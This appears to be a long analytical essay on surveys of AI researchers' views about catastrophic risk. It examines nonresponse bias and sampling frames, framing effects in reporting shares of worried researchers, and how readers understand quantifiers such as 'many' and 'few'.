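The NLP survey has no response rate in the usual sense, because there was no list of invited people and nobody knows how many saw an advertisement and ignored it. Michael and colleagues advertised the survey on a mailing list, on Twitter and in Slack channels, and handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin. They also wrote personally to 568 senior authors. The survey was completed by 480 people, 327 of whom had published enough to qualify. The 5% is the share of the target population that completed the survey.

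### Is the response rate a good guide to bias?

*Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarised the 2023 results. A commenter replied that a 15% response rate was too low to learn much from, and pointed out that leading medical journals, such as JAMA, ask for rates above 60%. In their paper, Grace and colleagues instead compare their rate with an analysis of 199 surveys, which had a median response rate of 26%. The analysis suggests that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations should get about 10%. By that standard 15% is normal for a survey of this kind, but a survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias.

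In 2008, Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva published a meta-analysis of 59 studies that had some way of finding out how nonrespondents differed, such as official records. They found that the response rate was a poor predictor of bias, and that the bias often varied a good deal between questions within one survey.

This is because, in the formula, r is roughly the same for every question in a survey, but the difference between respondents and nonrespondents can be large for one question and close to zero for another. In the NLP survey, 37% of respondents had heard about it through Twitter, and 76% used Twitter at least to follow others. The survey would therefore probably greatly overestimate how many NLP researchers use Twitter. Its estimate of how many fear catastrophe could still be about right if Twitter users worry about as much as their colleagues do.

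A rule like JAMA's has some logic, because a response rate of 60% limits how wrong a share can be in the worst case. But a survey with a response rate of 15% is not necessarily more biased than one with 60%.

### What AI Impacts checked

Grace and colleagues tried to keep people's opinions from affecting whether they took part. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. The team announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders, and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. In a pilot, the team offered the money to half the group, and that half answered much more often. Payment probably reduces bias as well as raising the response rate, because it gives people who don't care about the topic a reason to answer.

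The team then looked for bias in several ways. Few sceptics can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction, since 95% of respondents finished the survey and, on average, 96% of those who saw a question answered it. In the FAQ, AI Impacts calculates that the median probability of extinction would still be 5% in the worst case, where the least concerned 5% quit and another 5% skipped the question.

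That calculation leaves out 492 people who opened the survey and answered nothing. They could see up to three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Some may have left because they object to such questions, as Dietterich did, though most probably left for more ordinary reasons. If all 492 would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 5%, adding them would lower the share who gave it at least 10% from 38% to 32%. The share who gave it at least 5% would fall from 58% to 49%, changing "most researchers" to "almost half".

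The team also compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, using public information about their careers:

- People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents.
- Women were 66% as common, though they made up only about a tenth of either group.
- Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.
- People in Asia were 84% as likely.

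Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face who ignored the invitation, had suggested to Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract junior people, who get less email, and people "keen to have their voices heard".

These imbalances seem to have had little effect on the results. Respondents in industry and academia both gave a median probability of extinction of 5%. Of the respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, compared with 58% of all respondents. Respondents who had studied in Asia gave a median of 10% for extinction, compared with 5% for others, so more replies from Asia might have raised the level of concern the survey found.

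But the team could look up only people's jobs and citations, not their opinions, so it couldn't tell from this comparison whether worried researchers were more likely to answer than unworried ones with the same careers.

The check most closely related to respondents' opinions is a question about how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% chose "a great deal", which the survey explained as having a particular interest in the topic. AI Impacts treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community, whose members are probably more eager to take part. Even if everyone who chose "a great deal" had given an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, removing them would lower the share who gave that answer from 38% only to 31%.

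Respondents who had thought about the subject little or very little gave a median of 5% for extinction, the same as the whole sample, so enthusiasts did not produce that median. The shares are less certain, because they can change while the median stays the same. One table in the paper's appendix could help check them, but it seems to contain a mistake. In that table, 71% of those who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, but the next table lists their median as 5%. If 71% answered above 10%, the median would have to be above 10% too.

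Removing enthusiasts also doesn't correct for sceptics who didn't respond. A researcher who finds talk of AI risk silly may never have thought about it much, and may delete the email on seeing who sent it. AI Impacts has two pieces of weak evidence on this. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford and of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its warnings about AI. Response rates before reminders were 8% to 9% for each combination, although Grace says this was not a careful experiment. In 2024 it gave people a link to explain why they were declining. Of the tens of thousands invited, twelve used it, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research.

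A stronger test, which AI Impacts itself suggests, would be to pay some people much more than $50 and see whether the reluctant ones who then answer are less worried. This may not be easy. Grace wrote on the forum that offering $100 in the previous survey had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

### When opinions affect who answers

Nonresponse does the most damage when it depends on the opinion the survey is trying to measure. Suppose 300 of 1,000 researchers are concerned about catastrophe. If 20% of the concerned and 10% of the others answer, the survey gets 60 concerned respondents and 70 unconcerned ones, so the share comes out at 46% instead of 30%. If more reminders doubled both rates, the response rate would rise from 13% to 26%, but the share would still be 46%.

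The calculation can also be reversed to get the true share from the reported one. If concerned people are k times as likely to answer as others, and the reported share is p, the true share is p / (p + k(1 − p)). The table shows the results for the NLP survey and for the lowest and highest AI Impacts shares at the 10% threshold.

| Reported share | Others 1.5 times as likely to answer | Concerned 1.5 times as likely | Concerned twice as likely | Concerned three times as likely |
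|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% (NLP survey) | 46% | 27% | 22% | 16% |
| 38% (AI Impacts, extremely bad outcome) | 48% | 29% | 23% | 17% |
| 51% (AI Impacts, control question) | 61% | 41% | 34% | 26% |

In the discussion under Grace's forum post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, similarly estimated that a reported 40% would really be about 20% if concerned researchers were three times as likely to respond as others. He thought an effect that large was implausible, because the invitation was about progress in AI and the biggest demographic differences in response were only about 1.5 to 1. A 1.5-to-1 difference between concerned researchers and others would mean that the 40% "might really be 30% or 50%".

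The commenter was not persuaded, partly because a computer science professor had said that the results didn't match conversations with colleagues. Grace asked why the professor's impression should be less biased than a survey. The question is fair, because the colleagues someone talks to are an even less random sample of researchers than AI Impacts' respondents.

Christiano's range seems a sensible guess for the AI Impacts survey, though it assumes that opinions affect participation no more than gender or employer does. The direction of the bias is also uncertain. Some safety researchers wrote to AI Impacts to make sure their colleagues had received an invitation, which suggests that concerned researchers are keener to take part. But sceptics who are tired of headlines about extinction also have a reason to answer.

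In the NLP survey, opinions could more easily affect who took part, because its publicity explained its purpose and people chose to follow a link that a friend or a stranger had posted. But only one of about thirty statements concerned catastrophe, so few people can have taken part because of it. O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering questions such as theirs probably don't represent the field perfectly.

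A low response rate could therefore plausibly shift these shares by about ten percentage points, enough to make the difference between "a third" and "half". It is much less likely to have made a rare opinion look common. The true share in the NLP survey could be 5% only if concerned researchers were almost eleven times as likely to respond as their colleagues.

### Who counts as an AI researcher?

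A response rate covers only the people a survey tried to reach. Those people come from the sampling frame, which is the list or definition used to select them. If the frame leaves out people who should be in it, even a 100% response rate would not correct the error.

All three surveys define a researcher as someone who has written papers, but they drew their samples from different sources. AI Impacts looked for people who had published at six leading venues in the previous year and found email addresses for 92% of them. Mitchell objected that these venues leave out FAccT and AIES, the main AI ethics conferences. Researchers who publish at those two conferences may worry more about present harms and less about extinction, or may worry more in general. Authors from the four venues that AI Impacts added in 2023 answered questions on existential risk much like those from the earlier venues, but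 all four were general venues.

The UCL team randomly selected invitees from 165,226 people who had posted papers in four AI-related sections of arXiv between January 2020 and February 2024. This much broader group includes scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool, and social scientists who study it. A quarter of the respondents did not say that their job mostly involved AI. So the low share who named extinction as their top worry comes from a different population as well as a different question.

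Language also affects who takes part. The UCL questionnaire was available only in English, and 8% of those who named a country worked in China. In the NLP survey, 58% of respondents were in the United States, compared with 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main society. Another 8% were in Asia and the Pacific, compared with 26% of members. The ACL's membership differs somewhat from the survey's target population, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. If NLP researchers in Asia resemble the Asian-educated respondents to AI Impacts, who gave higher probabilities of extinction, the NLP survey's 36% may be too low.

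Even when groups disagree, an imbalance in who responds has to be large to change the overall share much. In the NLP survey, 36% of respondents agreed that a catastrophe was plausible. Women made up 25% of respondents, and 46% of them agreed, which implies that about 33% of everyone else did. If women had made up 35% of respondents, the overall share would have been about 37%.

Engineers and scientists at AI companies who do not publish are the group these frames miss most. O'Donovan and colleagues expect researchers to become harder to reach as companies take over more of the field and keep more of their work secret. More than three quarters of their respondents worked in universities or research organisations, as did 73% of those in the NLP survey. Readers can learn little from either survey about the opinions of the people who build the most capable systems.

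## Does it matter whether a report counts the worried or the unworried?

In the 2022 survey of language-technology researchers, 36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe and 64% disagreed. A reporter with room for one number has to choose which group to count. Psychologists call this attribute framing, which means describing one property by either of two equivalent labels. In experiments on beef, basketball players and drinking water, the label usually shifts people's judgements modestly. It is less clear how far this applies to reports of expert opinion, partly because "not worried" is a much vaguer label than "fat" is for beef.

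### Three kinds of framing

"Framing" covers several different effects. Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998), in *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, sorted framing experiments into three types, partly to explain why the results seemed to conflict.

- In attribute framing, people judge one thing after reading about one of its properties. For example, they rate a research team after reading either its success rate or its failure rate.
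- In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. In the best-known example, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme would save exactly 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. People tend to choose the certain option when the text counts the people saved, and the gamble when it counts the people who die.
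- In goal framing, a message urges people to do something, such as wear a seat belt, by describing either the benefits of doing it or the costs of not doing it.

A sentence about the share of worried researchers is attribute framing, because it describes a group without offering a gamble or advice. The disease problem, the most famous framing experiment, involves a gamble, so it is a poor guide to how people read survey results.

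### The ground beef experiment

In *How Consumers Are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information* (1988), Levin and Gaeth asked consumers to rate ground beef on several qualities. Some saw it labelled "75% lean" and others "25% fat", and those who saw "lean" rated the beef more favourably. In an earlier experiment, people also said they were more likely to buy beef when it was described by its percentage of lean rather than fat.

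The difference shrank when the consumers tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth explain this with an averaging model, in which people combine their impressions from the label and the taste. Suppose "lean" alone would lead to a rating of 6, "fat" alone to a 4, and the taste alone to a 5. If people weight the label and the taste equally, the ratings become 5.5 and 4.5, and the gap falls from 2 points to 1.

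Knowledge of a subject seems to have a similar effect. Leong (2020) reports in *The Role of Implicit Information in Choice Architecture* that people who knew a lot about basketball were less affected by the framing of a player's record, but no less affected by the framing of a medical question. Most people who read about AI surveys don't know any AI researchers, so they can't check the label against their own experience, as people who tasted the beef could. The choice of label probably affects them more than it affects people who work in the field.

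### How large is the effect?

Researchers often measure framing effects with Cohen's d, the difference between the two groups' average ratings divided by the standard deviation (how much individual ratings vary). Across 30 attribute-framing results published between 1997 and 2003, the average d was 0.26. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the positive label would give a higher rating than a random person who saw the negative one about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if the label had no effect.

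The results varied widely, and 27% went in the opposite direction. The average for risky-choice framing in the same period was 0.44, so anyone who assumes that attribute framing is as powerful as the disease problem will probably overestimate it.

McDonald and colleagues (2021) reported a higher estimate in *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, which combined 146 experiments with a total of 49,564 participants. They found an effect size of d = 0.50 in experiments where each participant saw only one wording. They also found signs of publication bias, which arises when journals prefer striking results, and correcting for it made the effect smaller.

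Leong ran two more experiments on beef with hundreds of students, using the labels "85% lean" and "15% fat". The students again judged the "lean" beef more favourably, and the results convert to an effect size (d) of roughly 0.3 to 0.4. The original finding has held up well, though the size of the effect depends on the topic and on the question people answer. In studies of food labels, framing affects people's attitudes to a product more than their intentions, on which its average effect is close to zero.

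### Why would equivalent labels change a judgement?

One explanation is that labels call up good or bad associations, which affect the rating. For example, "lean" suggests health, while "fat" suggests grease. Levin and colleagues call this valence-based encoding, where valence means how good or bad something seems. On this account, framing is a bias because the associations add no new information about the meat.

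Kreiner and Gamliel's *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing* examines the related idea that people attend to the outcome named in the label and neglect the other. A person who reads "75% success" thinks about the successes and may hardly consider the 25% of failures.

A different explanation is that a speaker's choice of label gives the listener information. McKenzie and Nelson tested this in 2003 with a cup filled to the halfway mark. Their participants were more likely to call it "half empty" if it had been full before, and people who heard "half empty" were more likely to guess that it had been full. The cup's earlier state served as the reference point against which speakers judged its current level.

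Leong turned this into a game for 73 pairs of students. The speaker saw two cups and described one, the target, by how full or how empty it was. The listener saw only this description and guessed whether the target was fuller or emptier than the other cup. Both scored a point if the guess was right. Speakers used the "full" description in 76% of trials when the other cup was emptier, but in only 27% when it was fuller. Listeners guessed right 78% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the descriptions had conveyed only the target's level.

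Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore distinguish logical equivalence from information equivalence. Two descriptions are logically equivalent if each is true whenever the other is. They are information equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. "75% lean" and "25% fat" are logically equivalent, but a shopper who hears "75% lean" may reasonably infer that the beef is leaner than most.

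### What can a reader infer from "36% are worried"?

Suppose a reader doesn't know whether the share of worried researchers is above or below what the writer expected, and gives each possibility a 50% chance. Suppose also that writers say "36% are worried" 70% of the time when the share is above their expectation, and 40% of the time when it isn't. Otherwise, they write "64% are not worried". These rates are invented for illustration. On reading "36% are worried", the reader can work out the chance that the share is above expectation:

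(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.35 / 0.55 ≈ 64%

This 64% is a probability, and only by coincidence equals the share of respondents who disagreed. For someone who reads "64% are not worried", the rates are 30% and 60%:

(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.15 / 0.45 ≈ 33%

The two people have read the same survey result, but the first now thinks concern is probably higher than expected, and the second thinks it probably isn't.

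The strength of the inference depends on how many times more likely a writer is to count the worried when the share is high than when it is low. If a campaign group that warns about AI would count the worried whatever the survey found, readers learn nothing about the share from its choice. "High" here means higher than the writer expected, so a share of 36% is high for someone who expected 10% and low for someone who expected 60%.

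Real rates exist for other topics. Pander Maat, Staal and Holleman (2021), in *The Framing Preference for Large and Increasing Components*, showed 120 Dutch speakers figures for two successive years, such as the percentages of cats and dogs brought to an animal shelter. The later split was always between 65–35 and 80–20. Asked to describe the later year, people mostly named the larger part. In pairs without a natural success and failure, like cats and dogs, they named the smaller part 27% of the time if it had grown and 17% if it had shrunk. (These figures are for the part that the answer form listed first.)

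At those rates, someone who hears a speaker name the smaller part can put the chance that it has grown at about 62%, up from 50%. Hearing the larger part named raises the estimated chance that it has grown to only 52%, because speakers named it 95% of the time when it had grown and 88% of the time when it had shrunk. If writers on AI behave the same way, readers can infer more about a writer's expectations from "36% agreed" than from "64% disagreed", because most people would name the majority anyway.

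Which group a writer names also depends on the question being answered. In a second experiment, Pander Maat and colleagues asked 132 people to describe the change between the two years. This time, the part people named depended more on whether it had grown than on whether it was the larger one. A journalist writing about trends in opinion might therefore name the worried minority because it has grown, while one writing about current opinion would be more likely to name the majority.

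Readers seem to draw such inferences, though weakly. In an earlier test with 16 scenarios, Holleman and Pander Maat told people about one side of a split and asked whether that side had been lower or higher in a previous year. People chose "lower", meaning that side had since grown, 58% of the time.

### Is the reader making a mistake?

In 1986, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead a rational person to the same decision. Framing effects break this rule, so many psychologists treat them as evidence of irrationality.

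In *Framing Effects*, Sher and McKenzie reply that this conclusion assumes the choice of words conveys nothing. If people are more likely to quote a research team's "success rate" when its record is impressive, then a reader who thinks better of the team after reading its success rate is using real evidence. *On glasses half full or half empty* similarly argues that the debate should start with whether people interpret the description rationally, since nobody can judge a choice without knowing how the person understood the options.

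Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, in *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, object that the two labels suggest incompatible reference points. The share of worried researchers can't be both higher and lower than expected, so one of the two readers in the example must have the wrong impression. But that reader may still have reasoned well from the label they saw.

People may keep drawing the inference even when the label is uninformative, which would be harder for the information account to explain. Leong had 439 students read that a basketball player either "made 40%" or "missed 60%" of his shots. Some were told that a computer had picked the wording at random, and others that a fellow recruiter had chosen it. The students valued the player more when they read about the shots he had made, and the difference was about as large when the computer had picked the wording as when the recruiter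 had.

Leong then tried a torn label on a package of beef. In some versions, the tear left only the "lean" or the "fat" figure readable, so a friend who read it out had little choice of wording. The framing effect was again about the same size.

These results don't fit well with the idea that people deliberately work out why a speaker chose a label. Leong suggests that the inference is fast and mostly unconscious, so explicit knowledge doesn't stop it. Sher and McKenzie had made a similar point about smiles, noting that someone may look happy to us even when we know that a nerve disorder turns up the corners of their mouth. But associations could explain the results more simply, because "made" sounds better than "missed" no matter who chose the word.

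People did adjust in the second half of Leong's cup game, when speakers scored only if listeners guessed wrong. Speakers stopped choosing labels according to the other cup, and listeners guessed "fuller" about half the time whichever label they saw. This shows that people can stop relying on a label when they know the speaker wants to mislead them. It is weaker evidence about associations, because listeners only had to compare two cups, not rate anything as good or bad.

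The best evidence that inference can cause framing effects comes from a 2017 experiment by Leong, McKenzie and others. One group read a description with a positive or negative label and guessed the reference point. A second group received those guesses along with a full description that favoured neither label. The second group's ratings still differed in the usual way, even though only the guesses varied. So inferences about the reference point are enough to produce a framing effect, though associations may add to it in ordinary reading.

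Readers can also notice what a wording implies and reject it. Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How syntax promotes stereotypes*, studied sentences such as "Girls are just as good as boys at math", which state that two groups are equal but make one the standard of comparison. People who were better at spotting such implications were more likely to be swayed by them. The effect was smaller among people who said the sentences had influenced their judgement, but only when the sentences involved a stereotype they might want to reject. Someone with firm views on AI might notice that a headline makes concern sound surprisingly common and discount it.

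News readers are in a worse position than Leong's listeners, because they rarely know who chose the label or why. A headline writer may report the share who are worried because alarm attracts clicks, rather than because 36% was higher than expected. The experiments with the computer and the torn label suggest that knowing this can happen might not protect readers much.

### Does this apply to the opinions of experts?

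The evidence on attribute framing comes mostly from studies of products, medical treatments and the performance of people or organisations. When they reviewed earlier work, Sahn and colleagues knew of only four studies on politics or policy. These dealt with graduation rates among student athletes, organ transplants, crime, and drunk driving and wildlife conservation. None dealt with the opinions of experts.

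Their own experiment is a closer match, because it used factual statements about public problems. In January 2020, they surveyed 3,510 American adults from a nationally representative panel. About half read about a problem such as unsafe drinking water or the distance to the nearest hospital. Some read that 20% of cases were bad, and others that 80% were good. In the hospital version, they read either that 20% of Americans lived too far from a hospital to get adequate emergency care or that 80% lived close enough.

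| Reaction, on a scale from 1 to 7 | "20% bad" | "80% good" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 3.73 | 3.06 | 0.67 |
| Worry | 3.92 | 3.45 | 0.47 |
| Seriousness of the problem | 4.74 | 4.26 | 0.48 |
| Priority for government | 4.57 | 4.29 | 0.28 |

People were more worried after reading the smaller number, because it counted the bad cases. The differences were 0.16 to 0.36 standard deviations, similar to the average effect of attribute framing.

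The other half of the sample read about a problem and a policy, which was described as either raising the good share from 80% to 90% or cutting the bad share from 20% to 10%. The wording made no clear difference to their approval of the policy or their willingness to sign a petition or volunteer. A headline that counts worried researchers might therefore make readers more anxious about AI without changing which laws they support.

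Wording could well have a smaller effect on the 36% result than on these problems. According to Sahn and colleagues, framing effects usually grow with the gap between the two numbers, and 36 and 64 are closer together than 20 and 80. Also, a worried researcher isn't plainly bad in the way that contaminated water is. If 36% of the surgeons at a hospital worry about infections, a patient might take this as a sign of danger or of careful surgeons. Similarly, "36% of researchers are worried" could make AI seem more dangerous or make the people who build it seem more responsible.

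The association account therefore gives no clear prediction until someone specifies what readers are judging. The word "worried" will probably raise their estimate of how dangerous AI is, but it could also increase their trust in AI researchers. The information account is more definite. It predicts that people who read "36% are worried" will be more likely to think that concern is higher than expected.

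Researchers could help separate the two accounts by telling some readers what share to expect, for example that an earlier survey had found 30%. If the wording matters mainly because it suggests a reference point, the difference between "36% are worried" and "64% are not worried" should be much smaller among these readers. If the difference comes from associations, it should largely remain.

### Who is "not worried"?

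Surveys of researchers rarely divide people neatly into the worried and the unworried. Those not counted as worried can include people who firmly reject the danger, people who are unsure, and people who see a small but real chance of disaster.

| Share that a report might give | Who else is in the complement, besides firm sceptics |
|---|---|
| 36% agreed that a catastrophe is plausible (NLP survey) | People who leaned only slightly against the statement, or who would have agreed to a milder one |
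| 38% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance (AI Impacts, 2023) | People who gave it at least 5% but less than 10% |
| 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (Field) | People who chose the neutral midpoint |
| 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry (University College London) | People who worry about extinction but worry more about something else |

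In the AI Impacts figures, 62% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. About a third of that group put it at 5% or more, and at least two in five did not rule it out, so a report that calls the whole group "not worried" could mislead readers.

The wording "not worried" makes the problem worse. Read literally, it covers everyone outside the worried group, including people with no opinion, but someone who says "I'm not worried" usually means that they feel calm. "Unworried" suggests calm more strongly, and "unconcerned" can suggest that a person doesn't care.

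"36% are worried" and "64% are unworried" are often not logically equivalent, so if readers react to them differently, that may not be a framing effect in the strict sense. Political scientists distinguish equivalency framing, where both descriptions state the same fact, from emphasis framing, where they state different ones. In the NLP survey, "36% agreed" and "64% disagreed" are equivalent because respondents who took a side had to choose between agreeing and disagreeing. Replacing "disagreed" with "are not worried" adds a claim about feelings that the survey didn't measure.

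A writer who wants to count the researchers below a threshold can state what they answered instead of calling them unworried. "62% gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance" is clumsy, but it doesn't imply that someone who answered 9% has no worries.

### Stating both sides

A report can also give both numbers: "36% agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe, and 64% disagreed." All the explanations above suggest this should reduce the effect of framing. Readers would have both sets of associations in mind and be less likely to neglect one side. They would also learn less about the writer's expectations, since the writer didn't choose between the two groups.

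Some evidence comes from risky-choice problems such as the disease problem, where the same option is described as "200 people will be saved" or "400 people will not be saved", and each description leaves out the other group. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* examines 81 variants of such problems, with samples of 906 and 521 people. It notes that the usual framing effect can grow, disappear or reverse depending on whether the descriptions give the positive side, the negative side or both. Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to cause part of the effect, though choosing between a gamble and a certain outcome is a different task from reading a survey result.

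Showing people both versions separately may not be enough. Leong cites a study by Aczel, Szollosi and Bago in which people responded differently to two equivalent descriptions even when they saw one right after the other. If a newspaper gives the number of worried researchers in its headline and the number of unworried ones in its tenth paragraph, many readers will see only the first. Putting both numbers in the same sentence is safer, though their order could still influence readers.

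Giving both shares also takes more space, which is one reason speakers normally give only one. When a headline has room for just one number, readers can work out the other themselves. In a review of framing research, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) make the general point that "we can always reframe an issue to ourselves or other people". With a survey percentage, readers can do this by subtracting it from 100 and then asking which answers make up the remainder.

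## What do readers understand by "many", "some" and "most" experts?

"Many" is a verbal quantifier, a word that gives an amount without a number, so readers of a sentence such as "many researchers agreed" can't calculate the share who did not agree. Linguists and psychologists have measured which amounts people connect with such words. People mostly put the words in the same order, with "few" below "most", but they disagree about the boundaries between them. A share of 36% is hard to put into words because it lies close to the boundary between "few" and "many".

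### Three ways to measure a word

Researchers can give people a word and ask what number it means. In 1987, Stephen Newstead and colleagues asked people how many marbles "several" would be out of a set of 12.

Van Tiel, Franke and Sauerland (2021), in *Probabilistic pragmatics explains gradience and focality in natural language quantification*, showed 600 people pictures of 432 circles, some red and some black. People completed the sentence "___ of the circles are red" in their own words, though the instructions discouraged exact numbers. Seventeen expressions, from "none" to "all", made up 87% of the answers. None of the vaguer words had a sharp cutoff, and people used each one mostly for a narrow part of the range in which it is literally true.

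In that experiment, 36% would be about 156 red circles. The expressions "less than half", "some" and "several" rank between "few" and "half" by the amounts they describe, while "many" ranks above "about half". So a person describing 156 red circles would be more likely to say "some" or "less than half" than "many".

In the third method, researchers give people both the word and the amount and ask whether they match. Most recent experiments do this because it produces a lot of data quickly. But someone reading "many experts" in a headline has only the word and must imagine the amount, a task closest to the marble question. Readers may accept "many" as a description of 36% and still imagine a much larger share when they see the word alone.

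### Where does 36% fall?

Stateva, Stepanov and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Linguistic Variation in the Meaning of Quantifiers*, gave 108 people short descriptions of events with exact numbers, such as how many of 150 guests did something. People rated from 1 to 5 how well sentences with different quantifiers, such as "some", described each event, and the team counted 3 or more as acceptable. "Few" was acceptable only for shares well below 50%, and scored best below 25%. English speakers accepted "some" for anything from 3% to about 80%. "Most" scored well from about 50% upwards. Only 28 participants were English speakers, so the exact limits are uncertain.

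That experiment did not include the English word "many", but Sarafoglou, Haaf, Szymanik and colleagues (2026) tested it on 178 people in *Are Semantic Representations Stable?*. Each person read a sentence such as "Many of the dots are green", then saw either a percentage or a picture of 432 dots in two colours, and answered "true" or "false". Everyone did both versions, about a week apart. The table gives the share at which half of the answers would be "true".

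| Word | Acceptable range in English (Stateva and colleagues) | Usually "true" with a printed percentage (Sarafoglou and colleagues) | Usually "true" with a picture of dots (Sarafoglou and colleagues) | Does it fit 36%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Well below 50%, best below 25% | Below 41% | Below 37% | Yes, but not a typical case |
| Some | 3% to about 80% | Not tested | Not tested | Yes |
| Many | Not tested | Above 43% | Above 32% | Only in the pictures |
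| Most | About 50% and above | Above 53% | Above 49% | No |

People who read "36%" would usually reject "many", while people who saw a picture with 36% green dots would usually accept it. For the picture, more than half of the answers would be "true" whether a writer called the share "few" or "many", because the ranges for the two words overlap at 36%.

The difference between text and pictures arises partly because people misjudge dots. When only 46% of the dots had the right colour, people accepted "more than half" half of the time. That accounts for a shift of about 4 percentage points, but "many" shifted by 11, so misjudgement is probably not the whole explanation.

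The statistical model behind these figures shows how quickly answers change around the boundary. It describes each person's use of a word with three numbers: a threshold *b*, above which the word can be true, a vagueness *a*, and an error rate *g* for slips such as pressing the wrong key. For a share *c* above the threshold, the chance of answering "true" is

*g* + (1 − 2*g*) × (1 − e^(−(*c* − *b*)/*a*))

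Below the threshold, the chance is the error rate, *g*. For "many" with printed percentages, the threshold averages 40%, the vagueness 3.4 points and the error rate 3%. A person with these settings would call "many" true 3% of the time at a share of 36%, and 92% of the time at 50%. With dots, the threshold averages 26% and the vagueness 8.9 points, so a person with those settings would call "many" true about two thirds of the time at 36%.

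People set different thresholds for these words. With printed percentages, the thresholds for "many" had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. If the thresholds follow a bell curve, about a quarter of people would usually accept "many" for 36%. In *Most quantifiers have many meanings*, Ramotowska, Haaf and colleagues (2024) found four groups among 71 people, each with its own way of matching words to percentages. They also point out that some people may consider a share in the middle neither "few" nor "many".

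Each person uses these words more consistently than people do as a group. Sarafoglou and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 63 people answered the same questions twice, about two weeks apart. The share each person required for a word moved slightly, but each person kept the words in the same order. People who required an unusually high share for "most" the first time nearly always did so again (a correlation of 0.92), but the correlation for "many" was only 0.55.

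The thresholds also depend on how researchers analyse the answers. An earlier analysis of the same experiment used a different type of model, one that accounts for how long people take to answer. It put the limit for "few" at about 23% and the threshold for "most" at about 65%, compared with roughly 50% for both in the reanalysis. By the earlier estimate, 36% is clearly too large to be "few". In both analyses 36% is too small to be "most", but 41% and 43% are not fixed definitions.

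### A large number or a large share

"Many" is also ambiguous in a way that percentages can't settle. In 1989, the linguist Barbara Partee distinguished two readings of a sentence such as "Many researchers are worried". *How many manys?* gives a formula for each. On the number reading, the sentence is true if at least *x* researchers are worried. On the proportional reading, it is true if the share of researchers who are worried is at least *k*. Context has to supply the values of *x* and *k*.

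"Many" can mean a large number or a large share. If 1,000 people in a field of 100,000 sign a letter, "many experts signed" is true in the first sense but false in the second, because only 1% of the field signed.

The two readings can differ widely in surveys of AI researchers. The 36% in the NLP survey is about 118 people, and the 3% who named existential risk in the University College London survey is about 126. If 118 people are "many", so are 126. A writer who relies on the number reading can use "many" for almost any opinion if the survey is large enough.

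People judge "many" by the count when they have no total to compare it with. In *VAQUUM*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2025) showed 203 people photographs of between 2 and 100 objects and asked them to rate, on a slider, the accuracy of sentences such as "There are many apples in the image". Ratings for "many" rose steadily with the number of objects, and ratings for "few" fell. The objects' size and how much of the picture they filled mattered much less. A photograph of apples doesn't show what share of all apples they are, just as a headline about "many researchers" usually doesn't give the total number of researchers.

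Writing "many of the" instead of "many" can rule out the reading in which "many" means a large number rather than a large share. Ramotowska and colleagues used the phrase in their test sentences because it makes people think of a proportion. "Many of the researchers who answered" is therefore clearer than "many researchers", although readers still have to guess how large the share is. It is also a stronger claim. If 3% named extinction, a writer could defend "many researchers named extinction" but not "many of the researchers who answered named extinction".

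### More than someone expected

The share that readers understand by "many" also depends on what they expected. Linda Moxey and Anthony Sanford found that people think of a larger share when they read that many people enjoyed a party than when they read that many doctors are female. Most people expect guests to enjoy a party, so it takes a larger share to count as "many". A speaker's choice of quantifier can also reveal what the speaker expected.

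*How many manys?* discusses a related use of "many" to mean more than expected. For example, someone who eats four burgers for lunch has eaten many burgers, even though four is a small number.

"Many" is a poor word for correcting a mistaken belief. Suppose one reader thinks hardly any AI researchers worry about catastrophe, and another thinks nearly all do. After reading "many AI researchers worry about catastrophe", the first might imagine, say, 15% and the second 70%. Both can accept the sentence without changing their minds much, and neither learns that the survey found 36%.

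Experiments have found that "few" stands for a larger share when the whole group is small. Three people in a team of ten might be "few", but the same share of a field with 10,000 researchers sounds like a lot of people. Newstead and Kenny Coventry also found that the size and function of objects affect which quantifiers people think suitable.

Experimenters often try to remove such expectations. Ramotowska and colleagues used sentences with invented words, such as "Many of the gleerbs are fizzda", and Sarafoglou and colleagues used coloured dots. Their figures show how people use these words when they have no expectations, and the boundaries could be quite different when the words describe AI researchers. Readers who think of AI researchers as enthusiasts may well count 36% who find a catastrophe plausible as "many", even though they would reject the word for 36% of a set of dots.

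### "Some" and the size it leaves open

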